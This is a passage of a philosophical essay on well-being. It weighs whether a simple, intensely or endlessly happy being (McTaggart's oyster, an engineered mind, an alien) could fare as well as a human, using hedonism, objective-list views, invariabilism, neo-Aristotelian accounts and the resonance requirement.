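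Both sides have to accept something implausible, and Kraut's view is less obviously true than he thinks, though none of this proves that McTaggart was right. We can be confident that a good human life is better than an oyster's life of the same length, or even one a hundred times longer, but we should be much less sure if the oyster's life is 10,000 times longer.

### What hedonists say about the intuition

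Hedonists don't have to trust Kraut's reaction to the oyster as much as he does, and they can explain it in several ways. The philosopher Michael Huemer, quoted in *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32*, points out that a million years and a billion years feel almost the same when we try to imagine them. We are also bad at judging how small amounts accumulate. If a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick were folded in half fifty times, it would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people would guess less than a hundred feet.

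We can't picture 800,000 years, which is a good reason to distrust our first reaction to an oyster that lives that long. It isn't a reason to trust the opposite reaction, since people who find the oyster's life obviously better can't picture 800,000 years either. Nor does it help hedonists with cases that involve ordinary lifespans. Two people could each live for 80 years and feel exactly the same pleasure, while only one of them has real friendships and understands the world. If that person is better off, hedonism is false.

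Huemer's second explanation is that we imagine being bored. When we picture a lifetime of uniform mild pleasure, we think of how tedious we would find it and how damaged our minds would have to be for us to put up with it. These thoughts can make a slightly good life seem neutral or even bad. But the oyster isn't bored, because boredom is unpleasant and the oyster's life contains more pleasure than pain at every moment. Anyone who imagines a tedious life is therefore imagining a different life from the oyster's.

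This reply seems right, and it matters most for whether the oyster's life is good at all. In *Perfectionism and Hedonism*, Crisp changes his own story so that the soul must choose between ten years as an oyster, with the pleasure of the warm bath, and a life of any length as a plant, which feels nothing. Many people will think the plant's life has no value, however long it is. If the oyster's ten years are better than nothing, then it gets some benefit from pleasure alone, though this doesn't show that its life could be as good as Haydn's.

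Hedonists also need to explain why people value love and knowledge so highly. Crisp observes that we usually enjoy these things, and suggests that we came to value them for their own sake through cultural evolution, because people who do so end up with more pleasure. A hunter who cared about success for its own sake probably brought home more food and won more esteem than one who hunted only for fun. Someone who loves her friends for themselves probably enjoys friendship more than someone who keeps count of what she gets from them.

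But this explanation could apply to pleasure as well. Creatures that enjoyed food and sex left more descendants, which explains why we pursue these pleasures whether or not pleasure is good. Crisp would have to say that we know pleasure is good more directly, by feeling it. That may be true, but Kraut says much the same about looking at a painting or being with his children.

Crisp has a better argument, about a novelist who writes a great book out of a sense of duty to art but enjoys neither the writing nor the praise she receives. He asks whether her life is really good for her. It is natural to doubt it, which suggests that achievement without any enjoyment may be worth little to the achiever. This doesn't show that enjoyment is all that matters, because perhaps a good life needs both. Hooker attributes a view of this kind to Joseph Raz, who thinks people do well by engaging wholeheartedly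 and successfully in worthwhile pursuits. On Raz's view, both the novelist and the happy being in its simple version are missing part of a good life, since she lacks wholehearted engagement and it lacks worthwhile pursuits.

Hooker himself thinks each half is good without the other. Suppose a man discovers a drink he savours every night before bed. The drink has nothing to do with his projects, but it seems to make him slightly better off. Hooker would therefore allow that pleasure does the oyster some good. He adds that passive pleasures like this might still rank below the other goods in the way Kraut describes, so that no amount of them would be worth choosing over a significant amount of friendship or knowledge.

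### When the pleasure is intense

Most of the case against the oyster depends on how faint its pleasure is, and the engineered mind's pleasure isn't faint. If each of its years is worth 10,000 units, it matches the value of a whole human life in less than ten months. We therefore don't have to compare vast stretches of time or worry about underrating a life barely better than nothing. Parfit's two futures may even support the case for the engineered mind, because if "ecstasy" means only very intense pleasure, the Century of Ecstasy could be better than the Drab Eternity without containing any love or knowledge.

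McTaggart's theory is less favourable to this mind than his oyster example suggests. According to Broad, he held that beyond a certain intensity, further pleasure adds less and less value, so there is a limit to how much value pleasure can add in a given time, but no such limit for love. Five minutes of sufficiently intense love could therefore be worth more than five minutes of any pleasure, and the engineered mind could catch up only by living longer. On this view, we cannot set the mind's yearly value as high as we like, but McTaggart's reason for making love the only exception is far from obvious.

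Our intuitions about the engineered mind are also weak because we may be unable to imagine how happy it is. Parfit considers Robert Nozick's Utility Monster, a being that gets so much more happiness out of resources than we do that utilitarians would apparently have to give it everything. Its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as ours. Parfit says we can't imagine such a life even dimly, and so can't use it to test a moral principle. It is safer to imagine the engineered mind feeling a more familiar pleasure, such as that of the best hour of your life, without a break.

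Even then, many philosophers think something is missing. Crisp (2006), in *Hedonism reconsidered*, traces the decline of hedonism partly to the old complaint that it is a philosophy fit for swine. The complaint applies directly to the engineered mind. Van der Deijl (2018) explains in *Is pleasure all that is good about experience?* that hedonism implies any rich and varied life is worse than a very simple one that contains more pleasure.

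Kraut illustrates the complaint with a three-year-old girl who can enter Nozick's experience machine. The machine stimulates its user's brain to give her any experience she chooses, and the girl chooses an uninterrupted experience of eating chocolate cake. Every two years she comes out and, having never known anything better, chooses the same again. Kraut thinks that she does badly because her experience is so narrow, and that she would do just as badly if the cake were real and never made her ill.

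The example is persuasive, but partly because the girl could have grown up. She had the capacity for friendship, music and curiosity, and the machine kept her from developing it. The engineered mind never had these capacities, so nobody has stunted it. Kraut's other example avoids this problem. In it, we go to hear an orchestra with an unusual sound and receive all the pleasure of the concert without any of the music. Kraut says we would be disappointed, because listening is a good experience mostly because of the sound.

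On Kraut's view, only experiences make a life good, but pleasure is just one part of what makes them good. Someone looking at a painting sees its colours, wonders what the figures are doing, feels several emotions and tries to understand what the artist meant. All of this makes the experience good for him. Van der Deijl similarly includes novelty, compassion and a sense of self-understanding among the things that can make an experience better, as long as the person enjoys it.

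A hedonist can answer that the concert-goer is disappointed because she wanted music, while the engineered mind wants nothing else. But suppose we gave the mind music too and left its pleasure just as strong. If this would improve its life even slightly, pleasure can't be all that matters. It plausibly would, though the gain might be small compared with what the mind already has. Kraut's examples of the concert and the chocolate cake don't show that a life of unbroken ecstasy is bad, or that an ordinary human life with much less pleasure is better.

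### What the missing goods would add

Kraut thinks a person who hears Bach in the experience machine is no worse off than one who hears the same notes in a concert hall. Many objective-list theorists disagree, because they think love and knowledge are good for us partly by connecting us with something outside our own minds. These theorists then need to explain why that connection benefits anyone, especially someone who doesn't care about it.

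In *The good life as the life in touch with the good*, Lovett and Riedener (2024) propose the Contact Account, on which your life goes well for you to the extent that it is in contact with impersonal goods and badly to the extent that it is in contact with impersonal bads. They define impersonal goods as things that warrant a positive response, such as admiration or protection, from anybody. Examples include a beautiful landscape and a person's kindness.

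Contact needs a definition, because causing something good isn't enough. Suppose a reckless driver in ancient Rome causes a chariot accident, two people fall in love while helping the injured, and Leonardo da Vinci is one of their descendants. The driver helped to bring about the *Last Supper*, but its beauty doesn't benefit him. Lovett and Riedener require that a disposition show itself, as petrol's flammability does when the petrol burns. The flammability also causes an arsonist's imprisonment, but it doesn't show itself in the imprisonment.

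Dispositions can connect a life with a good in either direction. Leonardo's talent shows in the beauty of his painting, and that beauty shows in the delight of its viewers. So he benefits from having made the painting, and they benefit from seeing it. Lovett and Riedener calculate someone's welfare by multiplying the value of each good by how closely the person is in contact with it, adding up the results, and subtracting the same sum for bads.

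The account explains the goods on the usual lists well. In a friendship, your friend's kindness shows in the help you receive, and your sense of humour shows in the pleasant evenings your friend has with you. Important knowledge is impersonally good, and it shows your ability to reason and pay attention. If you also marvel at what you have learned, your wonder puts you in contact with whatever is wonderful about it. A list that only names friendship and knowledge doesn't explain what they have in common.

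The account gives a different result for each version of the happy being. The alien's long sequences of vibrations show its skill, so it benefits from making them if they have impersonal value. If they are as pointless as counting blades of grass, Lovett and Riedener's example of a worthless task, making them does the alien no good, though it may still benefit from the pleasure. The simple and engineered versions have little except pleasure. Lovett and Riedener think pleasure is usually impersonally good and benefits you when it shows itself in your life, for instance by making you like your situation and try to prolong it. The engineered mind presumably likes its situation very much, but a creature entirely unmoved by its pleasure might not benefit at all.

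One reason for caution about the account is that it derives what is good for someone from what is good impersonally, and the torturer's happy retirement suggested that the two can differ. The account also implies that a person whom a stranger rescued in infancy benefits from the heroism itself, and not only from surviving, even if she never learns of it. This seems doubtful. The word "contact" is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already believe that unnoticed goods benefit us.

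The account doesn't rule out McTaggart's conclusion either. It adds up contact with the good, so a faint pleasure that lasts long enough could amount to more than a human life of friendship and discovery. To prevent this, Lovett and Riedener would have to limit how much the pleasure contributes or accept something like Kraut's orders of goods. Their account explains why love and knowledge are good for us, but not how they compare with pleasure.

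Hooker thinks only some of the three missing goods belong on the list, which for him contains pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. He tests each candidate by imagining two lives as similar as possible except that one contains more of it, then asking whether that life is better for the person and what best explains the difference. The comparison of two 80-year lives above used the same test.

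He leaves beauty off the list because of a dilemma. If beauty is like deliciousness, there is no fact about whether a thing is beautiful beyond whether people find it so, and finding more things beautiful benefits you only through the pleasure or friendships it brings. If beauty is objective, so that people can be right or wrong about it, then appreciating it may be a kind of important knowledge, which is already on the list. Either way, the happy being isn't worse off for lacking a separate good of beauty, although Moore thought the enjoyment of beauty was one of the two greatest goods.

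The second half of the dilemma is less convincing than the first. You can know from a critic you trust that a piece of music is beautiful, but this seems to benefit you much less than hearing it and being moved. If so, appreciation involves more than knowledge. Hooker could reply that the rest is pleasure, but Kraut's example of the orchestra casts doubt on that.

Hooker also uses a test of sympathy, mainly to decide whether being morally good benefits the good person. He argues that if we feel sorry for someone because their life lacks something, we must think that having it would make their life better for them. We feel sorry for people without friends or any understanding of important matters, unless they have enough of something else to make up for it. Hardly anybody feels sorry for an oyster because it has no friends. This may be because we find it hard to sympathise with an oyster,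 or because friendship, though good for us, would not be good for every creature that can feel pleasure.

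## Whether one standard of well-being fits every kind of mind

If friendship benefits humans but would do nothing for an oyster, then an oyster is no worse off for lacking friends, just as we are no worse off for lacking gills. Whether this is right depends partly on whether the same theory of welfare is true of both humans and oysters. Invariabilists think that one theory is true of every being that has welfare. Variabilists deny this, and they are right if different theories are true of even two such beings. Lin (2018), in *Welfare Invariabilism*, grants that variabilism seems natural because beings with welfare differ so much, but he argues that the differences don't support it.

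### What each view implies

Suppose the correct theory of well-being for humans lists two goods, pleasure and love. In a year, a human gets 60 units of welfare from pleasure and 40 from love, while the oyster gets 0.01 from pleasure. If the theory holds for every subject, the oyster and the engineered mind both lack something that would make their lives better, however ecstatic the engineered mind is. If pleasure is the only good for them, they lack nothing, and the oyster's welfare is low only because its pleasure is faint.

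On the invariabilist's view, a being without love lacks a good, but it doesn't necessarily suffer anything bad. If love would have added 40 units to its well-being, it has 40 fewer than it might have had, and its total can still be positive. At 10,000 units a year, the engineered mind could lack love and still be better off than any human, unless love outranks pleasure in the way Kraut suggests. An invariabilist who thinks the happy being is badly off must also claim either that its total is low or that a life without love is bad in itself, as loneliness is for someone who wants company.

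Invariabilism also doesn't require every subject to be capable of getting every good. Understanding mathematics may be good for anyone who can do it, even though fish can't. One theory of welfare can therefore explain why a child and a fish need such different care, since each should get the goods it can enjoy.

A common example in favour of variabilism comes from Kraut, who held in *What Is Good and Why* (2007) that unimpeded flight is good for birds. It plainly isn't good for fish. But birds fly to find food, reach mates and escape predators, and fish swim for much the same reasons. If flight is good only because of what it leads to, it isn't one of the basic goods that theories of welfare try to identify. If it is good in itself, the variabilist has to explain why it is good for birds and not for fish, and saying only that they are different kinds of animal doesn't explain this.

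Invariabilists sometimes appeal to the way we talk. Višak (2022), in *Capacity for Welfare across Species*, quotes the philosopher Wayne Sumner, who says he applies exactly the same concept of welfare to his cat as to his friends. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because we could share one concept of welfare across species and still need several theories of what welfare consists in. "Healthy" presumably means the same thing when we say it of an oak and of a child, but very different things make them healthy.

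In *Rejecting Well-Being Invariabilism*, Fletcher (2009) uses "variabilism" for a different view, that what improves well-being in one context may not do so in another. He imagines two people whose lives have been equally solitary and miserable. Shortly before they die, one of them learns from a note left in his cell that gorillas can't swim, which he did not want to know and gets no pleasure from knowing. It is hard to believe that this knowledge makes him better off than the other. Fletcher thinks there may still be general principles about when a thing benefits someone. For instance, pleasure might benefit someone except when it is malicious, base or due to a false belief.

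A theory with exceptions like these could be true of every subject, so Fletcher's variabilism is compatible with Lin's invariabilism. The theory that love is good for any subject able to care about others also applies to everyone, yet it implies that the oyster misses nothing by being unloving. So a philosopher can deny that the happy being is deprived without being a variabilist. An invariabilist who thinks it is deprived must hold that love would be good for it unconditionally.

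Adding such conditions risks making invariabilism trivial, since we could also say that flight is good for any subject that is a bird. To avoid this, the condition must help to explain the benefit. The ability to care about people plausibly helps to explain why love is good for us, but being a bird does not explain why flight would be good in itself.

### The contented newborn

In the main argument of *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*, Lin grants for the sake of argument that different theories of well-being can hold for different subjects, and asks what would then happen to a child as he grows up. He is arguing against any theory on which things can be good for you only if you relate to them through fairly advanced mental abilities. One example is the view that only what you value is good for you, where valuing something involves believing that it is good. Lin calls such theories sophisticated.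 He calls hedonism and desire theory simple, because doing well according to them requires only pleasure or desires. An objective list that includes pleasure also counts as simple, even if other items on it require a great deal of intelligence.

The argument has five premises:

1. A newborn can be well off although he can't value anything, so no sophisticated theory is true of him.
2. If a sophisticated theory is true of typical adults, it must become true of the child at some point, presumably when he acquires the abilities it requires.
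3. The child could feel great pleasure and hardly any pain both before and after that point, and he might not use his new abilities for a while.
4. The sophisticated theory would put his welfare during that time at zero or below, although it was very high just before.
5. Merely acquiring an ability can't make someone's welfare collapse like this.

Lin concludes that no sophisticated theory is true of adults either. Suppose a child who can't yet value anything is content all Monday, and his life is going well. Overnight he becomes able to value things, but on Tuesday he doesn't yet value any. A sophisticated theory implies that his life has stopped going well, which is very hard to believe, because Tuesday feels exactly like Monday.

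A variabilist could reject the second premise by tying theories of well-being to species rather than abilities. The child has been human since birth, so the same theory applies to him throughout. But that theory must then explain how a newborn can do well, and to do so it almost certainly has to count something simple, such as pleasure. The variabilist could instead phase in the sophisticated theory, so that pleasure counts a little less each month. This avoids a sudden drop in well-being, but if the child stayed contented and still valued nothing, his well-being would fall to zero by the end of the transition just because he had grown up.

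The best reply is to count pleasure at every age and add further goods as the child becomes capable of them. The child then scores ten units on both days and will score higher once he cares about something and it goes well. This theory is simple in Lin's sense, so his argument doesn't apply to it. He argues against the view that pleasure stops benefiting us once our minds are complex enough, and his argument against that view is strong. It therefore supports the claim that the alien benefits from its contentment, however sophisticated its mind. But it leaves open whether love would be good for a being that could never love anyone.

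### An ancestor and its descendant

A similar problem arises over many generations. In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Plant (2025) argues that the life satisfaction theory, on which your life goes well to the extent that you judge it to be going well, is a desire theory that counts only desires about your life as a whole. A dog presumably never makes such a judgement, yet setting fire to a dog is obviously bad for it. A defender of the theory might say that only happiness matters for dogs, while both happiness and life satisfaction matter for adult humans. Plant objects that both would then have mattered for one of your ancestors, but only happiness for her parents, whose minds were only slightly less developed.

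How strange this is depends on whether life satisfaction replaces happiness as the basis of welfare or is added to it. Suppose each parent gets ten units of welfare a day from happiness. Their daughter is equally happy, but she is also the first in the family to judge, however dimly, that her life is going well, and this judgement is worth a tenth of a unit. If life satisfaction replaces happiness, she has only a hundredth of each parent's welfare. If it is added, she has 10.1 units and they each have ten, and the appearance of a new good no longer seems troubling. Everyone has to accept some boundary anyway, since some ancestor must have been the first whose life could go well or badly at all.

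The variabilist could go further and say that life satisfaction would have been good for the parents too, if they had been capable of it. But this gives up variabilism, because a single theory then holds for the whole family, and some members can't attain one of the goods.

Anyone who thinks that a life without love is positively bad for humans but not for simpler creatures still faces a damaging jump in welfare. Suppose that being loveless lowers a human's welfare by 30 units. Two loveless neighbours in the family tree could then feel the same and have almost the same abilities, but one would have a welfare of 10 and the other of minus 20. To avoid this jump, a variabilist who thinks lovelessness is bad for humans but not for oysters needs to make the reduction in welfare grow gradually with the ability to love.

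### Flourishing as a member of a kind

Followers of Aristotle have a more ambitious explanation of why goods differ between creatures. In "The Representation of Life" (1995), Michael Thompson thought that sentences such as "the domestic cat has four legs" describe a form of life rather than all or most of its members. That sentence is true even though some cats have lost a leg, and "the mayfly breeds shortly before dying" is true even though most mayflies die before they breed. He also thought that we need some grasp of that form of life to recognise an individual as defective.

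Philippa Foot built a theory of goodness on this idea in *Natural Goodness* (2001). She held that the features that matter are those that play a part in the life of the species, such as how its members feed, defend themselves and reproduce. Deep roots make an oak a better oak. A blue tit without the blue patch on its head is unusual but not defective, assuming the patch does nothing for the bird. Human life depends on language, cooperation and affection, so being unable to love is a defect in a human but not in an oyster.

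A good member of a species may still not be well off. A honeybee that stings an intruder and dies is doing what honeybees do, and the hive benefits, but it's doubtful that the bee does. Neo-Aristotelian accounts of human well-being nevertheless connect the two. As Ho (2017) describes them in *Well-being is Survival*, what benefits any living thing is to flourish as a member of its species, and health, pleasure, knowledge and close relationships are good for us because they contribute to our flourishing as human beings or are part of it.

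Ho objects that an individual can benefit in ways that violate the norms of its species. He imagines a rabbit, Mrs Muff, who grows wings and uses them to find food more quickly. The wings are good for her, though rabbits aren't supposed to have them. A neo-Aristotelian could revise the norms for rabbits or put Mrs Muff in a new species. Ho replies that we would then be adjusting the norms to fit benefits we have already recognised, so the norms can't explain those benefits.

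Foot could answer that wings help Mrs Muff to feed herself, and feeding is part of a rabbit's form of life. This answer works for wings, but not for a rabbit that somehow became able to enjoy string quartets. Music has no role in the life of rabbits, yet it would be odd to say that enjoying it did this rabbit no good.

Ho's own view is that only survival benefits a living thing in itself. McTaggart's oyster, which lives on indefinitely, would then be doing about as well as anything could. The view also seems to imply that if two creatures survive equally long, one in ecstasy and the other in agony, neither is better off. This is far less plausible than anything the species account implies about rabbits.

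### Beings that belong to no species

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, rearranging its molecules into an exact copy of him. The Swampman walks and talks like Davidson, but he has no parents and no evolutionary history, so he arguably belongs to no species. If friendship were good only for members of a species in whose life it plays a part, it would not be good for him, even though he would enjoy his friends' company exactly as Davidson did. This is a good reason to think that a subject's own capacities, rather than its species, determine what can benefit it.

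It is hard to see why a designed mind's well-being should depend on what its maker intended, though that intention might seem to supply the missing standard. Suppose one company sets out to build a mind that does nothing but feel ecstasy, and succeeds. Another tries to build an affectionate companion, makes a mistake, and ends up with exactly the same mind. Judged by what their makers intended, the first mind is flourishing and the second is a failure, though their experiences and abilities are identical. A maker's purpose sets the standard for a good knife without making sharpness good *for* the knife.

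Dog breeds are kinds that people have partly designed. *Flourishing dogs* (2016) discusses Martha Nussbaum's view that animals are entitled to flourish according to the norm for their species, and her suggestion that the norm for a dog's breed matters too. It argues instead for an individualised conception of welfare. A bulldog with a face so flat that it struggles to breathe illustrates the difference. Laboured breathing may be normal for the breed, but it is bad for the dog, and we can tell this from the dog's distress without consulting a breed standard.

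Judging each being by its own capacities avoids these odd results, but it might make doing well too easy. The engineered mind can only feel pleasure, and it feels as much as it can, so it makes full use of its capacities. If that is enough for doing well, as perfectionists think, then a designer can guarantee a perfect life by leaving out almost every capacity.

### Whether a mouse can be as well off as a human

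Višak defends something close to this consequence with her equality view, on which all welfare subjects have fundamentally the same capacity for welfare. A happy mouse could then, in principle, be just as well off as a happy human. Whether the mouse's welfare also counts for as much is a separate question, about moral status. Višak says most philosophers who write on the subject instead accept what she calls the difference view, on which animals with greater cognitive or emotional capacities also have a greater capacity for welfare. Kagan, for example, thinks that people are generally much better off than dogs, and dogs much better off than fish.

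She draws support from how scientists compare farm animals. Mark Bracke scored farming systems from 1 to 4 on how well they met their animals' needs. Hens in battery cages got full marks for food and water but only 2 for rest, because they had no perch and stood on a wire floor. Across all the needs he considered, the hens averaged 2.16 and dairy cows at pasture 3.19. Bracke concluded that the cows were better off, without adjusting for which animal was cleverer.

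But these scores measure how close each animal comes to having all its needs met, so a cow and a hen with top scores may not be equally well off. Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears, whom Višak quotes, think it's relatively easy to estimate how near an animal is to its own maximum well-being, but hard to compare one species' maximum with another's. A scientist who advises farmers on how to keep hens can make that estimate without comparing hens to other species.

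Višak also challenges Kagan's view that humans do better partly because they have goods such as friendship and achievement. Faria (2024), in *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, a review of the book, recounts her reply, which asks why a lack of relationships should make a naturally solitary animal worse off than a social one. This reply is effective if the only evidence that friendship is good for every creature is that humans benefit from it. Still, a social animal might gain something that a solitary one doesn't, even if the solitary animal lacks nothing it needs.

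Her evolutionary argument is that pleasure and pain help an animal choose among its options, and she thinks this function is the same in a mouse and a human, so the range of feeling is probably similar too. Faria points out that intensity might vary with physiology and with how the brain works, and that sensitivity to pain varies widely even among humans. The evidence on intelligence is mixed, since some aspects of it seem to make feelings more intense and others less. The question is unsettled for real animals, but the argument has little force for the happy being, because neither McTaggart's oyster nor the engineered mind had to evolve. The intensity of each one's pleasures is stipulated, and if pleasure is what matters, their capacities for welfare differ enormously.

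To treat them as equals, we need a theory on which welfare depends on how completely a being fulfils itself. Višak favoured such a theory in an earlier chapter, where she concluded that a dog or squirrel that is as well off as it can be fares just as well as a human who is as well off as a human can be. A fully satisfied oyster would then get 100 units a year, the same as a flourishing human, rather than 0.01. According to Faria, Višak also thinks that a longer life gives a subject a greater capacity for welfare. If so, the oyster would overtake an 80-year human life in its 81st year. Even McTaggart thought this would take an enormously long time. A theory that gives such a faint pleasure the same value as everything in a good human life seems to ignore how the two lives feel.

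### Losing a good and never having it

In "Death" (1970), Thomas Nagel described an intelligent adult whose brain injury reduces him to the mental condition of a contented infant. A custodian meets all his remaining wishes, so he has no cares. Nagel thought most people would regard this as a severe misfortune, above all for the man himself, although he doesn't mind it. He added that a contented infant is not unfortunate, and that the injury is a misfortune for the adult because of what he was and what he could have gone on to do.

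Suppose the welfare of the man in Nagel's example was 100 units a year before his injury and is now ten. He has lost 90 units a year, while a being that has always had ten has lost nothing. They differ in their histories, but their lives may be going equally well now. The man's loss therefore explains why we pity him but not a baby, but Nagel's example doesn't settle whether ten units a year is a good life for a being that never had more. People who compare the happy being to a brain-damaged adult assume a loss that the happy being never suffered.

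The example raises a difficulty for the self-fulfilment theory, however. Before the injury, the man had ambitions and friendships, some of which were going badly. Afterwards he wants only a full stomach and a dry bed, and he has both. If he is now completely fulfilled, he seems to be better off than before, which Nagel's readers find unbelievable. A defender of the theory could judge his welfare by the self he had before the injury. But then his welfare depends on capacities he has lost, and we need to know how long they continue to matter.

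Hedonism has a related difficulty, because it implies that the man lost nothing if the injury left his pleasure exactly as it was. Those who count pleasure as one good among others can say that Lin's newborn does well because it feels pleasure, and that Nagel's adult is worse off because he has lost his friendships and understanding.

An example from McMahan suggests that we pity the man because of what he had and could have kept, not because his condition is abnormal for an adult human. McMahan imagines a chimpanzee that develops a mind like a human child's after gene therapy, then falls back to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee through brain damage. It is now normal for its species, but it seems to have suffered a terrible loss because it had greater mental abilities and could have kept them.

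People can suffer this kind of loss without becoming less happy. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* suggests that taking a pill that replaced people's desires with ones that are easier to satisfy could be worse for them if they would rather honour their present attachments. A woman who loves her brother might refuse to swap that love for an equally strong and more reliable enthusiasm for crosswords. The engineered mind could not have suffered such a loss when its makers gave it a taste for pure pleasure, because it had no earlier attachments to replace.

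"Never able to have it" can also mean several things. Peter Vallentyne distinguishes a capacity, which a being can use now, from a potential, which it could develop later. Most adults have the potential to play a simple piece on the piano, but only a few have the capacity. A human infant has the potential for love, and losing it would be a great loss even if he had never loved anyone. The oyster has no such potential unless we count what a future surgeon could do to its nervous system. If missing out on such remote possibilities counted as deprivation, pigs and humans alike would be deprived because they are not geniuses.

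### Whether a good must be able to matter to its subject

The idea of resonance is the main obstacle for a philosopher who accepts all this but still holds that love would be good for the oyster, whatever its potential. Peter Railton argued in "Facts and Values" (1986) that what is good for someone must have some connection with what he would find attractive, at least if he were rational and aware. He thought a conception of someone's good would be "intolerably alienated" if that good could leave him entirely cold. Connie Rosati developed the idea in "Internalism and the Good for a Person" (1996), arguing that something can be good for someone only if she is capable of caring about it.

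Pleasure passes this test easily if feeling it involves liking it. Love passes in an unusual way, because loving someone consists largely of caring about them. No being could love and be wholly unmoved by it, so the oyster couldn't have love and fail to benefit. The dispute is about whether it would be good for the oyster to become a creature that loves.

Railton's reference to being rational and aware doesn't show that love would be good for an oyster. An oyster with a much better mind might wish that its simpler self could love, but the oyster has no more reason to defer to that creature than you have to defer to the preferences you would have as an angel. If we allow any imaginary improvement, we could also ask what a mountain would want if it could think. Rosati's version is stricter. Imagined conditions count only if the person, thinking calmly in ordinary circumstances, would care about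 the judgments she would make under them. The oyster has no view about whose judgments matter, so it can't meet this requirement.

A strict reading of resonance would imply that growing up able to love isn't good for a newborn, since he has no such view either, but surely it is. Railton and Rosati were writing about persons, but their idea could be extended to infants on the grounds that the newborn will soon care about his family and be glad that he does. An oyster would have to change so much that it is doubtful the same subject would be there to be glad. Resonance therefore gives a fairly good reason to say that the oyster isn't missing love, though the reason depends on how little would connect the oyster to the creature that replaced it.

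The argument is much weaker if a modest change would make the alien able to love. If a few conversations could make it interested in other minds, love could engage its concerns, and the alien might be missing something even though it is content.

### The grass-counter and the happy Sisyphus

Resonance requires only that a good be able to engage its subject, so something could engage a subject without being good for it. John Rawls came closer to accepting that whatever engages a subject is good for it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined an intelligent man who supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls would first look for another explanation, such as a neurosis that makes the man avoid people. But if it is simply the man's nature to enjoy this and nothing else, and nobody can change it, Rawls thought that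 his good lies in a life organised around counting grass.

Many readers disagree, and some of them may be reacting to the suspicion that Rawls set aside. When a clever man avoids all company to count grass, we naturally assume that he is unhappy or unwell, and it is difficult to drop this assumption just because the example tells us to. The alien's long sequences of vibrations raise no such suspicion, since its whole species may have spent its evenings in this way for millions of years. For neo-Aristotelians this makes a real difference, because the man is a defective human and the alien may be an excellent member of its kind. But if the two get the same satisfaction from equally trivial work, and neither could ever care about anything else, it is hard to believe that the man is worse off merely because his neighbours are different. (Sharon Street has used similar characters, whom she calls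 ideally coherent eccentrics, to argue about where value comes from, which is a further matter.)

Resonance supports Rawls on one point. If the man could never care about a friend, putting him in a room full of friendly people wouldn't improve his life. But counting grass may still be worth very little to him beyond the pleasure he takes in it.

Richard Taylor made the problem harder in *Good and Evil* (1970). In the Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to forever roll a stone up a hill, only for it to roll back down each time. Taylor supposed that the gods also took pity on him and gave him a powerful desire to roll stones, perhaps by putting some substance in his veins. His work achieves no more than before, but it is now exactly what he wants to do. Taylor thought that this gave Sisyphus's life meaning, and that our own lives likewise get their meaning from our will to do what we are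 doing.

Susan Wolf replied in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010) that a life is meaningful only if the person is drawn to an activity that is worth being drawn to. Sisyphus is drawn to rolling his stone, but the activity isn't worthwhile. Wolf also thought that finding something fulfilling partly involves seeing it as good in a way that doesn't depend on oneself. So the gods have either deceived Sisyphus into seeing value that stone-rolling lacks or dulled his mind so that he no longer notices its futility. Either way, his contentment makes him less enviable than Taylor supposed.

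Some of our unease about Sisyphus comes from the way he got his desire. He once had other interests, and the gods overrode them, so he resembles both Nagel's patient and the person who takes the pill. If the gods had instead created him from nothing, already in love with stones, they would not seem to have injured him, and his happiness would seem good for him as far as it goes. Wolf's objection would still apply, because the work would still be pointless. But she was writing about meaning, and a meaningless life can still contain a great deal that is good for the person living it.

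Wolf's point about error applies to only some happy beings. The oyster and the engineered mind never judge that what they are doing is worthwhile, so they can't be mistaken about it, and they have no intelligence that the gods could have dulled. The alien does make such judgements. If it spends centuries on a sequence because it believes the result is magnificent, Wolf would want to know whether that belief is true.

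## Whose values decide whether a life is good

Wolf's question about the alien assumes that the alien's belief could be true or false. Suppose two people knew everything else about its life: how the vibrations fit together, what the alien feels when it finishes a sequence, and what it would think of its work after a thousand years of reflection. They could still disagree about whether the alien spends its centuries well. More facts of the same kind wouldn't help them, because they lack an agreed standard.

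The standard might come from the judge's own values or from the being's. It might come from the reactions of an impartial observer, or from values that some group shares. A realist will say that it comes from none of these, because some lives are good whatever anyone thinks of them. (Mill and Sidgwick's question about who is in a position to compare pleasures is one about knowledge, and we can assume here that the judge has all the knowledge there is.)

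### The judge's own values

The best reason for judges to use their own values is that they have no others to use. Someone who asks whether to be glad that the alien exists is asking what to care about, and she can answer only by consulting what she cares about. Even if she defers to the alien, she does so because she values letting others have the last word on their own lives.

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith gave an example of someone who judges another's life from his own point of view. Smith thought the loss of reason was by far the most dreadful of human calamities, yet the man who has lost it "laughs and sings, perhaps, and is altogether insensible to his own misery". Since the man is cheerful, the spectator who pities him can't be sharing his feelings. According to Smith, the spectator considers what he himself would feel if he were in the same state and could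 also look at it with his present reason. Smith granted that doing both at once might be impossible.

If a sane man can't be trapped inside madness, the spectator pities someone who doesn't exist. Such a man would be horrified, but the man who laughs and sings is not trapped in that way. According to AdamSmithWorks' *Smith on Sympathy and the Loss of Reason* (2021), sympathy can also turn us inward and make us reflect on our own place in the world. Here the spectator seems to learn how much he values his reason and would hate to lose it.

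Smith also notes that we blush for a rude man who has no idea he is being rude. The spectator's standards seem appropriate here, because behaviour can be rude whether or not the person notices. It is much less clear that a man can be miserable without noticing. We may still be right to pity him for what he has lost, as we pity Nagel's brain-injured adult, but the happy being has lost nothing. When the spectator puts himself in the oyster's place, he imagines a human mind shut in a shell, but an oyster has no such mind.

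If each judge's values settle the matter, the happy being's life is as good as the judge thinks it is. Moore would find little of value in the engineered mind's life, and Bentham a great deal. The alien could also judge us. It might pity us for dying before we can finish even a short sequence, and it would have as much authority to judge our lives as we have to judge its life. We could avoid the contradiction by saying that human lives are good by human standards and poor by the alien's, but then we still wouldn't know whether a human life is good for the human.

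### The being's own values

Whoever lives the life is a more plausible authority on that question. A man who can't stand opera may buy his sister a ticket because she loves it. He buys it out of concern for her, but whether it is a good present depends on her tastes. Similarly, our boredom with the alien's sequences seems irrelevant to whether they are good for the alien, which finds them absorbing and is doing very well by its own values.

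The oyster and the engineered mind may have no values. Valuing something seems to involve more than liking it, since a smoker can like cigarettes and wish he didn't. An oyster can't form a view about what it likes. If only considered values count, we can't use this standard to judge two of our three versions.

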